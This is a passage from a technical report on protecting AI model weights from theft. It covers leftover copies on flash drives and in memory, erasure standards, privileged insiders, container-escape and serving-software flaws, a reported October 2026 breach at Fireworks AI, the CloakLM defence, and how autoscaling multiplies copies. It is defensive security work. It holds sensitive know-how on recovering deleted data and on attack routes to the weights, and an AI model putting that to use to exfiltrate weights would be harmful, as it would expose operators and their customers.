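That storage can be a directory on the host, known in Kubernetes as a hostPath volume. SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's service for large AI clusters, uses one to cache weights on local NVMe drives. Each deployment has its own cache directory, so two deployments of the same model on one host can leave two copies.

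KServe has a local model cache for the same purpose. An administrator names a model and a group of hosts, and KServe downloads the model to each host's local drive. Its controller deletes the files when the administrator deletes the cache entry. But KServe's *LocalModel Installation* lists deleting cached models as an optional step in uninstalling the feature. A team that skips this step may leave models on the drives after removing the software that would have deleted them.

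A shared filesystem can also put weights on local drives, even if the operator chose it to avoid local copies. Linux can keep data from an NFS server in a local cache, and some parallel filesystems have a similar feature.

| Where the weights are | Who deletes them, and when |
|---|---|
| The container's own files | The container runtime, when it removes the container |
| The pod's temporary volume (emptyDir) | Kubernetes, when the pod leaves the host |
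| A directory on the host (hostPath) | Nobody, unless the operator arranges it |
| KServe's local model cache | KServe, after an administrator deletes the cache entry |
| A volume that NVIDIA's NIM Operator created for a model cache | The NIM Operator, after someone deletes the cache entry |
| The local cache of a shared filesystem | The cache software, usually when space runs low |

The fifth row has an exception. According to NVIDIA's *Caching NIM Models*, the NIM Operator, which manages NVIDIA's packaged models on Kubernetes, removes the volume only if the cache was configured for the operator to create it. A team that supplied its own volume has to delete it.

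### Why deleted data stays in flash

When a program deletes a file, the filesystem removes the name and marks the space as free, but the data stays on the drive until something overwrites it. Before then, someone with root access can recover the file by reading the drive directly.

Overwriting the file first would solve this on a magnetic disk, but not on flash. Flash memory consists of small pages grouped into blocks. A drive can't rewrite a page without first erasing the whole block, which may hold other data. Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, explain how drives get around this:

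1. The operating system writes data to a numbered address. The drive's controller stores the data in an empty page and records the location in a map.
2. When software overwrites that address, the controller writes the new data to a different page and updates the map.
3. The old page keeps its contents, although the operating system no longer has an address for it.
4. When the drive is idle or runs short of empty blocks, the controller picks a block, copies any pages still in use to another block, and erases the first one.

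The copying in the last step can create extra copies of old data. Wei and colleagues put 1,000 small files on a drive, took it apart and found up to 16 outdated copies of some files.

Drives also contain more flash than their advertised capacity, and the controller uses the extra as working space. The drives that Wei and colleagues tested had between 6 and 25% extra. On a 12 TB drive, that would be 0.72 to 3 TB, enough to hold most or all of the example fleet's model where ordinary software can't reach it.

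To read leftover data that ordinary read commands can't reach, a thief normally has to remove the drive's chips or take control of its controller. Wei and colleagues built a chip reader for $1,000 and estimated that a simpler one would cost $200 and need only moderate skill. A chip reader would not help against a drive that encrypts its contents.

### Commands that erase

The host sends a TRIM command (called Deallocate on NVMe drives) to tell the drive which addresses the filesystem no longer uses. Most current drives then return zeros for those addresses, so software on the host can't recover the data. The controller still erases the flash on its own schedule. Many Linux systems send TRIM once a week, so a deleted model can stay readable to root for several days.

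Formatting a filesystem creates a new, empty index and leaves most of the old data in place, though the usual Linux tools also send TRIM for the whole area by default. NVMe drives have a separate Format command that can erase the user data or destroy the drive's encryption key. The command can also run without secure erasure, so the person running it has to select one of those options.

Block erase resets the flash, including blocks that have no address. Cryptographic erase destroys the key to data that the drive or host had encrypted, but leaves the encrypted data on the drive. SNIA, a storage industry association, lists cryptographic erase as suitable for all types of device (2024). NVMe's Sanitize command can perform either type of erase and also covers the spare flash.

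### Tests of drives in 2011 and 2019

Wei and colleagues wrote recognisable patterns to 12 flash devices, including USB drives, and tried various ways of erasing them. They then read the chips directly.

Eight drives reported supporting a built-in erase command. One of them encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. The command worked reliably on four of the other seven. Two drives erased only the first address unless they had recently been reset, but they reported the failure. The last drive reported success but left all its data intact, and the researchers could still mount the filesystem.

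Erasing through ordinary software was also unreliable:

| Method | Data recovered from solid-state drives |
|---|---|
| Deleting a file | 4.3 to 91.3% |
| Overwriting a file, then deleting it | 0.01 to 75.7%, depending on the method and run |
| Deleting files, then overwriting free space 100 times | 79 to 87% |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Usually none after two passes, but about 1% after 20 passes on one drive |

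At the rates in the first row, between 43 and 913 GB of a 1 TB model would remain. That range is a poor guide to a current host, because drives have changed a lot since 2011 and none of the drives tested used NVMe. Weights would also be harder for a thief to reassemble than the test patterns, because they lack the sequence numbers that were added to the patterns to make reassembly easy. A model with large gaps may not work. But current flash still can't overwrite data in place, so erasing a single file remains unreliable.

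Many drives now encrypt everything they store, even if the owner never sets a password. Meijer and van Gastel (2019), in *Self-encrypting deception*, examined how well nine models of self-encrypting drive from Crucial, Samsung and Sandisk protected data when locked and switched off. They judged five compromised and a sixth probably compromised. For two more, the result depended on the settings. They considered only the Samsung 950 PRO, the one NVMe drive they examined, probably safe.

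The most common fault was that the encryption key didn't depend on the password. The drive checked the password before unlocking, but it already held everything it needed to decrypt the data, so someone who changed the drive's software to skip the check could read all of it.

These attacks used keys that still existed, so they don't show that cryptographic erase fails. But when Samsung's 840 EVO updated its record of keys, it left the old record elsewhere in flash about one time in 20. A drive with this design could in principle report that it had destroyed a key while a copy remained. In casual office use, the 840 EVO overwrote the old record within about a week. Samsung told the researchers that the 850 EVO and later drives no longer move the record around.

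The makers of the tested drives confirmed the problems and released or began developing firmware updates. Meijer and van Gastel did not test Seagate's drives, but CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported Seagate's claim that its self-encrypting models had certified protection against these threats. Meijer and van Gastel advised owners to add software encryption, which outsiders can inspect more easily. Software encryption used to slow computers down noticeably, but ordinary processors now have instructions that handle most of the encryption.

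### What the 2025 standard asks

The US standards institute NIST publishes the best-known guidance on sanitization, which means making data on a storage device infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. The current version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 edition on 26 September 2025. US federal agencies must follow NIST's standards for their systems, but companies can choose whether to.

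NIST's 800-88 guidance has three levels of data sanitization. Clearing removes data through the drive's normal interface and protects against recovery with ordinary software. Purging, for example by block erase or cryptographic erase, is meant to protect against laboratory recovery methods too. Destroying makes the device unusable. In *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure company Blancco, Connolly reports that the new edition prefers purging to clearing.

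Revision 2 of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* gives less technical instruction than Revision 1. NIST says in its announcement that the focus has moved from individual erasures to running a sanitization programme across an organisation. For most techniques, the guidelines now refer readers to IEEE 2883, a standard on erasing storage, or to another approved standard. They also cover how far an organisation can trust a vendor's implementation of an erase command, the problem Wei and colleagues ran into.

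NIST kept and expanded its own guidance on cryptographic erase. The new edition covers more types of key and explains how to wipe them and when keys held outside the drive may be acceptable. BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, notes that organisations also have to wipe any keys that protect or generate the data key. Otherwise, someone with an old encrypted copy of the data key could recover it.

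A cryptographic erase is hard to verify because encrypted data looks the same whether or not the key still exists somewhere. Wei and colleagues describe a method that destroys the key and then erases every block. An inspector can confirm the block erasure by taking a sample drive apart. The combined method takes longer, but it is worth the time for a drive that held an unreleased model.

### Who uses the drive next

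When a pod leaves a host, Kubernetes deletes its temporary volume but doesn't wipe the drive or destroy a key. Deletion normally protects the files from the next ordinary pod on that host, which can't read free space on the drive. A container with root access to the host's devices could recover them.

Files in a host directory are a bigger problem because Kubernetes doesn't delete them. Any later pod that mounts the directory can read the weights if the file permissions allow it. Operators can forbid host directories for most pods, as Kubernetes' baseline security profile does, and make exceptions for the programs that manage the cache.

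A cloud customer's virtual machine can use NVMe drives in the provider's physical server. When the customer gives up the machine, the provider rents that space to someone else. According to Amazon's documentation, dedicated hardware encrypts the local NVMe drives of its EC2 machines and destroys the keys when the customer stops or terminates the machine. A reboot preserves both the keys and the data.

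The customer can't inspect this process, and other providers may handle it differently. An operator can rely less on the provider by doing its own encryption of the cache. It should also check what happens to network disks and snapshots, which can outlast the virtual machine. Destroying the local drive's key has no effect on them.

A customer who rents a bare-metal server gets the whole machine and may be able to change its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. In 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium published a test of what one customer might leave behind for the next.

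Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, changed one bit in the firmware of its management controller, and added an administrator account. The management controller is a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. Eclypsium then returned the server and rented others from a different customer account until it got the same machine back, which it confirmed by the serial number.

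IBM had removed the extra account, but the changed firmware was still there, along with the controller's logs and root password. Eclypsium did not report whether customer data remained on the drives, so the test doesn't show how well IBM wiped them.

The result matters mainly for weights that a later tenant loads. A management controller can read the server's memory and send data over the network, so a malicious tenant could have left altered firmware behind and used it to copy the next tenant's model, even if IBM had wiped every drive perfectly. IBM acknowledged that someone with access to a rented server could overwrite the firmware, as Tech Monitor reported, but rated the problem low severity, while Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium later wrote that IBM appeared to be fixing the problem.

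An operator that rents physical servers should ask the provider whether it reinstalls all firmware between customers and how it erases the drives, because "wiping" could mean overwriting, block erase or key destruction. The operator can also destroy its own encryption keys before returning a server, without relying on the provider.

### A retired model on a reassigned host

Suppose that one host in the example fleet moves to a research team. Its 12 TB drive holds a retired 1 TB model that the new team has no permission to use. The team gets root access, and the drive stays in the server. The operator could prepare the host in several ways:

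| Preparation | What the new team can read as root | What someone could read from the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | Up to 1 TB until TRIM runs or new data replaces it | Possibly most of the model, until the drive erases the blocks |
| Reformat the filesystem without TRIM | Nearly all of the 1 TB | Nearly all of the 1 TB |
| Reformat the filesystem with TRIM | Normally nothing | Possibly most of the model, until the drive erases the blocks |
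| Destroy the encryption key | Encrypted data only | Encrypted data only |

The third column assumes that the drive doesn't encrypt its contents. If it does, someone reading the chips would also need the drive's key.

If the model is only deleted and the host runs TRIM weekly, the new team might be able to recover it for up to a week. The new team's own files won't necessarily overwrite it sooner, because a 12 TB drive has plenty of other free space. Deletion can also fail if an engine from the old team is still running, because Linux keeps a deleted file on the drive for as long as a program has it open.

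Reformatting a drive takes seconds and, with TRIM, protects the model from attackers who have only remote access. But someone has to confirm that the TRIM command reached the drive, because some storage controllers and encryption layers block it unless an administrator allows it. When TRIM is blocked, reformatting leaves almost the whole model on the drive.

The operator could also overwrite the drive, but each pass over 12 TB would take 50 minutes at 4 GB per second and might miss the spare flash. Block erase is usually faster and covers more of the flash.

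Key destruction takes less than a second and works against both readers, but the operator has to prepare for it before the model arrives. For example, the operator can encrypt the cache volume with a random key held only in the host's memory. Shutting down or rebooting the host destroys the key, so the host has to download the model again after every reboot. In the example fleet that takes at least 80 seconds, which is a minor delay unless hundreds of hosts restart together.

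Keeping the key off the drive also avoids the 840 EVO's problem. If the encryption software stores even a protected copy of the key on the same flash, overwriting that copy may leave an older one behind.

A single key for the whole volume is inconvenient if the operator wants to keep some of the models on it. Key Per I/O, a newer technique that SNIA describes, lets the host choose a different key for each write. The drive does not retain the keys when it loses power, and a separate key manager stores them. SNIA's example is erasing one person's data from a shared drive, but an operator could use the same method to erase one model and keep the others. Both the drive and the software have to support it.

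None of these steps covers copies on other drives. For example, the host's boot drive may hold a container image with the same weights, or an engine may have saved a converted version elsewhere.

### Drives that leave the building

Once a drive leaves the data centre, the operator no longer controls who can take it apart. Chandramouli and Hibbard warned in a July 2025 draft of the NIST guidance that attackers facing access controls and encryption may instead look for leftover data on discarded media. The draft also called for closer scrutiny of transfers inside an organisation.

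Repairs are harder to handle than planned sales. A failed drive may not respond to an erase command, yet its chips can still hold readable data. Manufacturers often expect customers to return faulty drives under warranty, but some offer contracts that let the customer keep them. An operator with valuable weights should buy such a contract or give up the refund. The operator also needs to remove the drives before sending a whole server for repair.

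To destroy the data physically, the operator has to break up the flash chips themselves, because the strong magnets that erase magnetic disks don't work on flash. Wei and colleagues put seven flash chips through a machine designed for erasing magnetic disks, and all the data survived.

The operator can sell a working drive after purging it, provided it checks that the purge worked and records the result under the drive's serial number. The NIST draft includes a sample certificate for this record. The operator should compare the certificates with its list of purchased drives, because a drive without a certificate may have left without being erased.

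Encryption with a key held elsewhere is especially useful for failed drives, since the operator can destroy the key even if the drive no longer works. This protects the weights only if the host encrypted everything it ever wrote to the drive. If the operator turned on encryption later, old plaintext pages may still be in the spare flash, and the drive needs a block erase or physical destruction.

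## Who can read the weights on a running host

Drive encryption stops protecting the weights when a replica starts, because the engine needs them in plaintext. From then on, permissions on the host and in the cluster determine who can read them. Many people and programs not usually considered administrators have permissions that let them read the weights.

### Copies in memory

A serving host often has a copy of the weights in Linux's file cache, which holds recently read files, as well as the copies on its drive and in accelerator memory. The cached copy remains after the engine stops, until other programs need the space. Programs without root can read it only by opening the file, so the file's permissions still apply.

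Some operators put the weights in a directory that looks like any other but keeps its files in memory. Kubernetes offers this as a type of temporary volume. The weights then normally never reach the drive, and they disappear when the pod leaves the host. But if the host uses swap space, Linux may move part of the directory to the drive, so the operator should turn swap off or encrypt it. The files also stay in the directory after the engine loads them, unless the operator has them deleted.

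An engine can also keep weights in host memory deliberately. If a model is too large for the accelerators, vLLM can leave part of it in host memory and fetch that part whenever a computation needs it. vLLM also has a sleep mode, which frees the accelerators for other work. The lighter level of sleep moves the weights to host memory so that the model can resume quickly, which means a sleeping model can still have a complete, readable copy on the host. The deeper level discards the weights, and the engine has to load them again.

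According to Jain and colleagues, PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses to manage accelerator memory, reserves large continuous blocks and fills them in the order it loads the model. Someone with only a raw copy of the memory can therefore often work out where each layer begins and what shape it has.

### Crash dumps and saved snapshots

Copies in memory normally disappear when a host shuts down, but several common tools write memory to a file.

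When a program crashes, Linux can save its memory in a core dump so that developers can find the cause. Many engines read weights by mapping the weight files into memory, and the dump leaves out mapped files by default. It can still include weights that the engine has copied into its own memory, for example to offload them. The crash handler on many Linux systems saves at most 32 GB by default, or about 3% of the example fleet's model, but an administrator who wants complete dumps may raise the limit.

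An ordinary core dump doesn't contain accelerator memory. NVIDIA's software can produce a separate dump that does, but developers have to turn it on, and a lightweight version leaves that memory out. If the operating system crashes, it can save a dump of the host's memory. Many Linux systems filter the file cache and the memory of ordinary programs out of this dump, but an unfiltered dump would include both.

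Companies often collect crash dumps in one place so that engineers can study them, and sometimes send them to a software vendor. Anyone with access to that collection can then read any weights the dumps contain, even without access to the host. An operator can turn off full dumps on serving hosts and allow them only on test hosts running a model that isn't sensitive.

Snapshots that shorten cold starts contain the weights by design. The operator starts one replica, waits until it is ready and saves its state. With NVIDIA's checkpoint tool and CRIU, an open-source program for saving running processes, this takes four steps:

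1. The tool pauses the engine's work on the accelerators.
2. It copies the contents of accelerator memory to host memory and releases the accelerators.
3. CRIU writes the engine's host memory, which now includes the weights, to files.
4. A new replica loads those files and continues from the saved state, without repeating the engine's setup.

Like a converted copy, the snapshot won't turn up in a search for weight files, and the registry's permissions don't cover it. If the operator encrypted the weight files, the snapshot puts a plaintext copy back on a drive or in an object store. It may also contain credentials the engine was holding.

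A snapshot works only with a matching engine and hardware, so operators often need new snapshots. If the example fleet updates its engine every week, saves a snapshot in each of its four regions and keeps each one for eight weeks, it will hold 32 snapshots of at least 1 TB each. Some systems leave the weights out of the snapshot and load them separately, which saves less time but avoids these extra copies of the weights. An operator that includes the weights should give the snapshots the same access rules and deletion schedule as the model.

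### Six kinds of reader

| Reader | Permission that gives access | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Root on the host | All files and memory on that host |
| Monitoring or security agent | A privileged container, or root with access to the host's files | The same, on every host that runs the agent |
| Cluster administrator | Permission to create privileged pods | Any host in the cluster |
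| Engineer in a debugging session | Permission to run commands in a pod or add a container to it | That replica's weight files, and often its memory |
| Deployment automation | Permission to create or change workloads | Everything those workloads can read |
| Infrastructure provider | Control of the hypervisor, or physical access | Potentially the memory of every machine it hosts |

A host administrator can also change the host's logs, so the operator should send log entries to another system as they occur, using an account that doesn't let the host's administrators delete them.

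Monitoring agents, which collect measurements or look for attacks, often need broad access. For example, NVIDIA's program for reporting accelerator statistics usually runs with the Linux privilege SYS_ADMIN, which covers so many operations that it is close to root. The company that supplies an agent may also be able to update it on every host at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A thief who controlled such an update channel could reach the whole fleet without attacking any host directly. An operator can limit this risk by testing each update on a few hosts first and giving agents only the privileges they use.

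In Kubernetes, people outside the administrator group can have an administrator's access, so an operator that reviews only that group's members would miss them. Anyone who can create pods can mount a host's files in one, unless a policy forbids it. The "nodes/proxy" permission, which some monitoring tools request, lets its holder contact a host's kubelet directly and run commands in any pod on that host. These commands bypass the cluster's audit log.

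Debugging sessions are hard to avoid, because some faults appear only under real traffic. An engineer may open a command line in a pod or add a temporary container with debugging tools. Kubernetes can also start a debugging pod that mounts the host's files, and this pod remains after the session until someone deletes it. Taking the replica out of service and reproducing the fault with a less valuable model is safer. If that fails, the operator can grant access to one host for an hour and record the session.

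Deployment automation creates and updates the pods that serve the model. Whoever controls it can replace the engine's image or add another container beside the engine, and the cluster will run that code with access to the weights. In many companies, developers control the automation by changing a settings file in a shared repository, so anyone who can approve changes to that file can in effect read the model. The automation's identity can also have more access than it needs. Unit 42 found that the service agent behind Vertex AI custom jobs could reach a project's storage buckets and its databases in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

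An infrastructure provider can read a customer's virtual machines through the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server among them. If the customer rents a whole server, the provider still has physical access to it and usually has access to its management controller. Some providers restrict their own staff. Amazon says its Nitro servers give employees no way to log in or read customers' memory, and the consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that contradicted this. Customers can't easily check such a claim themselves, though confidential computing can reduce how much they depend on it. An operator may also use many providers. According to Alluxio, which sells data-caching software, the inference company Fireworks AI uses accelerators in more than 10 clouds and 15 regions.

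Suppose 15 engineers have root on the example fleet's hosts, five others administer the cluster, and 60 developers can change the deployment settings without review. Three outside companies supply privileged agents. Any of these 80 people could copy the weights alone, as could anyone who took over a supplier's update system, though the company may count only the 15 engineers as having access. If one of the other 20 people had to approve every deployment change, no developer could copy the weights alone. If root access and cluster administration also required a second person's approval and expired after an hour, none of the 80 could.

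### From a container to the host

Containers on a host share its operating system, which is supposed to keep them apart. A flaw in that separation can allow a container escape, in which someone who controls an ordinary container becomes root on the host and gains access to every copy of the weights there.

CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw of this kind in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use NVIDIA accelerators. NVIDIA disclosed it in July 2025 after a report from Wiz and rated its severity 9.0 out of 10.

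The toolkit runs small helper programs as root on the host while a container starts. One of them accepted settings from the container's image that could change which code it ran. The creator of an image could therefore run code as root on any affected host that started a container from it, and could then read or change the files and memory of every other container on that host.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and in version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes hosts. Anyone who couldn't update immediately could turn off the affected helper. NVIDIA had fixed another escape in the toolkit in September 2024 and then had to correct that fix in February 2025, so this escape may not be the last.

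The flaw was most dangerous for companies that run customers' images on shared hosts. Jain and colleagues note that a large model usually takes up a whole host, which leaves no room for other customers' containers. In the example fleet, an attacker would first have to get a malicious image through the deployment system, and someone who can do that may be able to read the weights without escaping from the container.

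In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), the Wiz researcher Hillai Ben-Sasson says his team's break-ins at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP gave it access to millions of confidential items, including models. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, argues in the same article that containers are not a secure enough barrier between customers, and the break-ins support his view. Giving each customer a virtual machine separates them more strongly, and putting the most valuable model on its own host means no other customer shares the machine.

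### A flaw in the serving software

An attacker who takes over the inference engine doesn't need to escape from its container to read the weights, because the engine already has them. CVE-2025-32444, the flaw in vLLM's integration with the transfer library Mooncake, allowed such a takeover from another machine. It received a severity rating of 10 out of 10.

Replicas using the integration exchanged data over unauthenticated connections that were open on all of the host's network interfaces. vLLM loaded the incoming data as pickle, the format Wiz used to run code at Hugging Face, so any machine that could connect could run code with the engine's privileges.

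The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.6.5 until 0.8.5 fixed it, but only where operators used Mooncake. A firewall that let only the fleet's own replicas connect would have kept most attackers out, though not one who had already taken over a replica. Running the engine without root privileges would have protected other programs on the host but not the model. To limit what a thief can do with a compromised engine, the operator has to restrict where the engine can send data.

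### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Researchers found the flaws described so far and reported them to the companies concerned. In October 2026, however, criminals broke into Fireworks AI twice. Fireworks runs open-weight models for other businesses and lets them train their own versions. It later listed customers' model weights among the affected data.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. According to the company's first bulletin, summarised in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the intruder had read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include keys to other services. Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data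 or queries.

On 23 October, attackers breached an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and ran an "unauthorized workload" that exposed more customer data, according to a Fireworks notice quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

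In a fuller report on 9 November, Fireworks said the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A month earlier, the company had found no sign that anyone had accessed models. When a first bulletin reports no evidence of access, that may only be because the investigation is at an early stage.

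Press accounts differ on which intrusion exposed what. Bloomberg's story, carried by Claims Journal, links the incomplete models to the stolen credentials. 杨 gives a single list of data for both incidents that includes unfinished model weights. Greig mentions datasets and other AI-related data after describing the attack on the development machines. Bloomberg's version is the most specific, so the credentials probably exposed the weights, but the 24 October attack may have exposed some too. A person familiar with that attack told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files.

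None of these accounts gives the location of the weights, which could have been in an object store, on a drive or in a running machine's memory. They also don't identify the customers whose models were affected or the outside cloud provider, or explain how the attackers got into the provider. "Incomplete" could describe a model partway through training or a finished model with some files missing. A thief can often run an unfinished model that has all its files, but a model with missing layers may be useless. It is also unclear whether the attackers copied the weights or only had access to them.

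The thieves were probably after keys to AI services rather than model weights. Fireworks attributed the attack to a financially motivated group and linked it to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal such keys and use or resell the access at the owner's expense. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, count at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents that month, starting with Fireworks. A thief looking for keys can also find weights if the same credential gives access to both.

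Keys stored at Fireworks also led the attackers into other companies. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor traced a breach of its systems to a key it had given Fireworks. The key opened a storage bucket that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. Some files there contained more credentials, which gave the attacker access to other Cursor tools, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The attacker used another stolen credential to put a malicious version of a coding extension on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. Inc. Russia reports that Uber, another Fireworks customer, was notifying almost 150,000 drivers that their personal data had been stolen.

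In *Data security*, Fireworks AI promises customers that it encrypts models, datasets and adapters at rest. It also limits access to production systems to a "minimal subset" of staff and logs that access. But encryption at rest may not have hindered someone using a valid internal credential. The limit on staff access covers production systems, but the attackers on 24 October entered through development machines.

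杨 reports that Fireworks revoked the affected credentials, removed excess privileges and restricted connections between its networks. It also moved some customers' training jobs to an isolated environment and temporarily turned off self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets. Another operator could take most of these steps before a breach. In particular, it could keep customers' models off development machines and give each internal service a credential that works only for the accounts the service is handling.

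### Rearranging weights in accelerator memory

An attacker may also try to copy accelerator memory from outside the serving host. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make such copies useless by scattering the weights in memory. They assume that the host's operating system, drivers and inference engine can be trusted, and that the attacker controls another host in the data centre, controls another accelerator on the same high-speed network, or has attached a device to the PCIe link.

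CloakLM makes three changes to vLLM and PyTorch:

- It loads the layers in random order, so their addresses no longer reveal their order in the model.
- It scatters the 2 MB pages that hold the weights across accelerator memory, and can move them again while the model runs. The engine still finds each page through the accelerator's address map.
- It sends extra traffic over the PCIe link, which leaves less capacity for someone trying to copy the memory through it.

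The researchers tested models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on accelerators with 46 GB of memory. By default, more than 90% of the address ranges they examined corresponded to continuous stretches of physical memory, compared with fewer than 3% with CloakLM.

The researchers then tested CloakLM against two published attacks. From a copy of accelerator memory, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but not even 64 MB of a model protected by CloakLM. For the attack on the PCIe link, they simulated the listening device in software and used a small image classifier. Without CloakLM, they recovered the classifier exactly. With its layers in random order, the recovered copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

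These results show that CloakLM defeats two methods that rely on an orderly memory layout. The weights are still plaintext, and an attacker who knows about CloakLM could look for patterns in the numbers that show which pages belong together. Jain and colleagues didn't test such an attack, and they accept that determined attackers may eventually find a way around CloakLM.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the time to process a request once the model was running. Moving the pages took 1.6 to 3 seconds, and doing so every 1,000 to 1,500 steps made little difference to overall speed. More frequent moves slowed the model down.

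The extra PCIe traffic had a larger effect on startup, adding 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds for the 30-billion-parameter one. If the delay kept growing with model size at that rate, the example fleet's model would take about 20 minutes longer to start. In return, copying 48 GB over the link took more than 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds. An operator that needs fast starts can leave this part out, because the other two changes work without it.

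Jain and colleagues state that CloakLM does not protect against a fully compromised host operating system, hypervisor or firmware. An attacker with that access can read the address map and put the pages back in order, or copy the weight files from the drive. CloakLM therefore doesn't stop a host administrator, a privileged agent or someone who has escaped from a container. It might stop an employee of the infrastructure provider who attaches a device to the PCIe link, but not one who controls the hypervisor.

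## How autoscaling and host turnover multiply copies

The example fleet always has 1,000 hosts in service, but every day 100 of them leave and 100 others load the model. The number of drives that have held the weights therefore keeps growing, even though the number of copies in service stays constant.

### Drives that have ever held the model

Let N be the number of hosts in service, r the share that the operator replaces each day, and t the number of days. With one drive per host, the number of drives that have ever held a copy is at most:

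N(1 + rt)

For the example fleet after 30 days, the formula gives 1,000 × (1 + 0.1 × 30) = 4,000 drives, four times the number in service. This is a maximum because the formula assumes that no machine ever returns.

Many operators take replacements from a fixed pool, so machines do return. Suppose the pool has P machines in total and the operator picks each day's replacements at random from the idle ones. The expected number of drives ever used is then:

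P − (P − N)(1 − rN/(P − N))^t

The term after the minus sign is the number of machines that have not yet served the model. It shrinks every day as the operator picks some of them to serve it.

| Source of replacements | After 10 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machines every time | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Pool with 10,000 idle machines | 1,956 | 3,603 | 6,953 |
| Pool with 500 idle machines | 1,446 | 1,499 | 1,500 |

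A small pool keeps the total number of copies low, but nearly every machine in it has held the model within ten days. If other teams use the idle machines, the operator has to erase the model from each one before handing it over.

### Retired hosts that still hold it

A used drive matters only while someone can still recover the weights from it. Let L be the average number of days between a host leaving service and the operator clearing its cache. At any moment, the number of retired hosts that still hold the model is:

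rNL

| Time until the cache is cleared (L) | Retired hosts with weights | Including hosts in service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 1,004 |
| 1 day | 100 | 1,100 |
| 2 weeks | 1,400 | 2,400 |

If caches are cleared two weeks after hosts are retired, more copies are on retired hosts than on serving ones. Halving the turnover would still leave 700 copies on retired hosts, while clearing each cache within an hour would leave four.

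The formula assumes that hosts stay out of service until the operator clears them. The number can't reach 1,400 in the pool with 500 idle machines, but about 480 of them would hold the model at any time.

### How quickly real fleets change

The example fleet's 10% daily replacement rate is an assumption. Published figures usually count GPUs or replicas instead of machines, so they give only a rough idea of the real rate.

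DeepSeek's one-day figures are for hosts, with an average of about 227 in use and a peak of 278. The number in use must therefore have been at least 51 below the peak at some point. If the same peak recurred every day, a number of hosts equal to at least 18% of the peak must have left and rejoined each day. DeepSeek kept the freed hosts for other work, so many of the same machines probably came back.

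ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a similar daily cycle. *Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes its autoscaling software, which manages tens of thousands of GPUs. The software cut one chat service's overall GPU use by 41.3%. If the service still needed its former number of GPUs at the daily peak, at least 41% of those GPUs left and rejoined each day. At that rate, the formula for new machines would predict about 13,400 used drives in a month for the example fleet. But ByteDance scales within its own clusters, so the formula for a fixed pool fits better.

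ByteDance's software also keeps a replica running for a while after the software stops sending requests to that replica. If response times get worse, the replica can return to service immediately. The idle replica's weights stay in memory during this period.

A small service can replace its hosts faster relative to its size. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a language-learning model on Amazon's SageMaker that runs on one to eight hosts. The service waits 10 minutes between increases and 20 minutes between reductions. If it grew to eight hosts and shrank to one every day, and Amazon supplied different machines each time, up to 218 machines would have held the model after 30 days.

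Meta's fleets change far less. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto et al., 2026) describes a system that analyses posts and live videos on Meta's social media services. No user waits for an answer, so the system can queue work during busy periods instead of adding hosts. Over three months, one model needed 25 GPUs for its average load, but would have needed at least 99 to handle its busiest hour without queueing. The paper reports only nine fleet resizes.

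Meta's previous system also queued work, but sent it to the GPUs at a rate that engineers fixed by hand. In the new one, each replica rejects requests beyond a limit, and the system adjusts its sending rate in response, which keeps the GPUs busier. In a test on the same traffic, the new system served this model with 39 GPUs, while the old one had 68, including five as a safety margin. Each GPU ran a complete replica, so 29 fewer GPUs held the weights. But the lowest-priority work waited a median of about 6.6 hours during two peak days, compared with half an hour on the old system. Novotny and colleagues haven't tried the method on interactive traffic, so a chatbot operator may need more spare capacity.

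### Spare hosts and preloaded models

A warm pool is a group of hosts that an operator prepares before it needs them. If 50 spare hosts have each downloaded the model, they add 50 copies to the example fleet, even if they never answer a request.

How an autoscaler removes hosts when demand falls affects how many machines ever hold the weights. AWS's *Decrease latency for applications with long boot times using warm pools* explains that Amazon's autoscaler by default terminates hosts it no longer needs and launches new ones into the warm pool. If the setup process downloads the model, each time the autoscaler removes hosts it also puts the weights on new machines. The operator can instead return the old hosts to the pool, so that fewer machines ever hold the weights, but anything left on a host, including an intruder's software, can then return to service with it.

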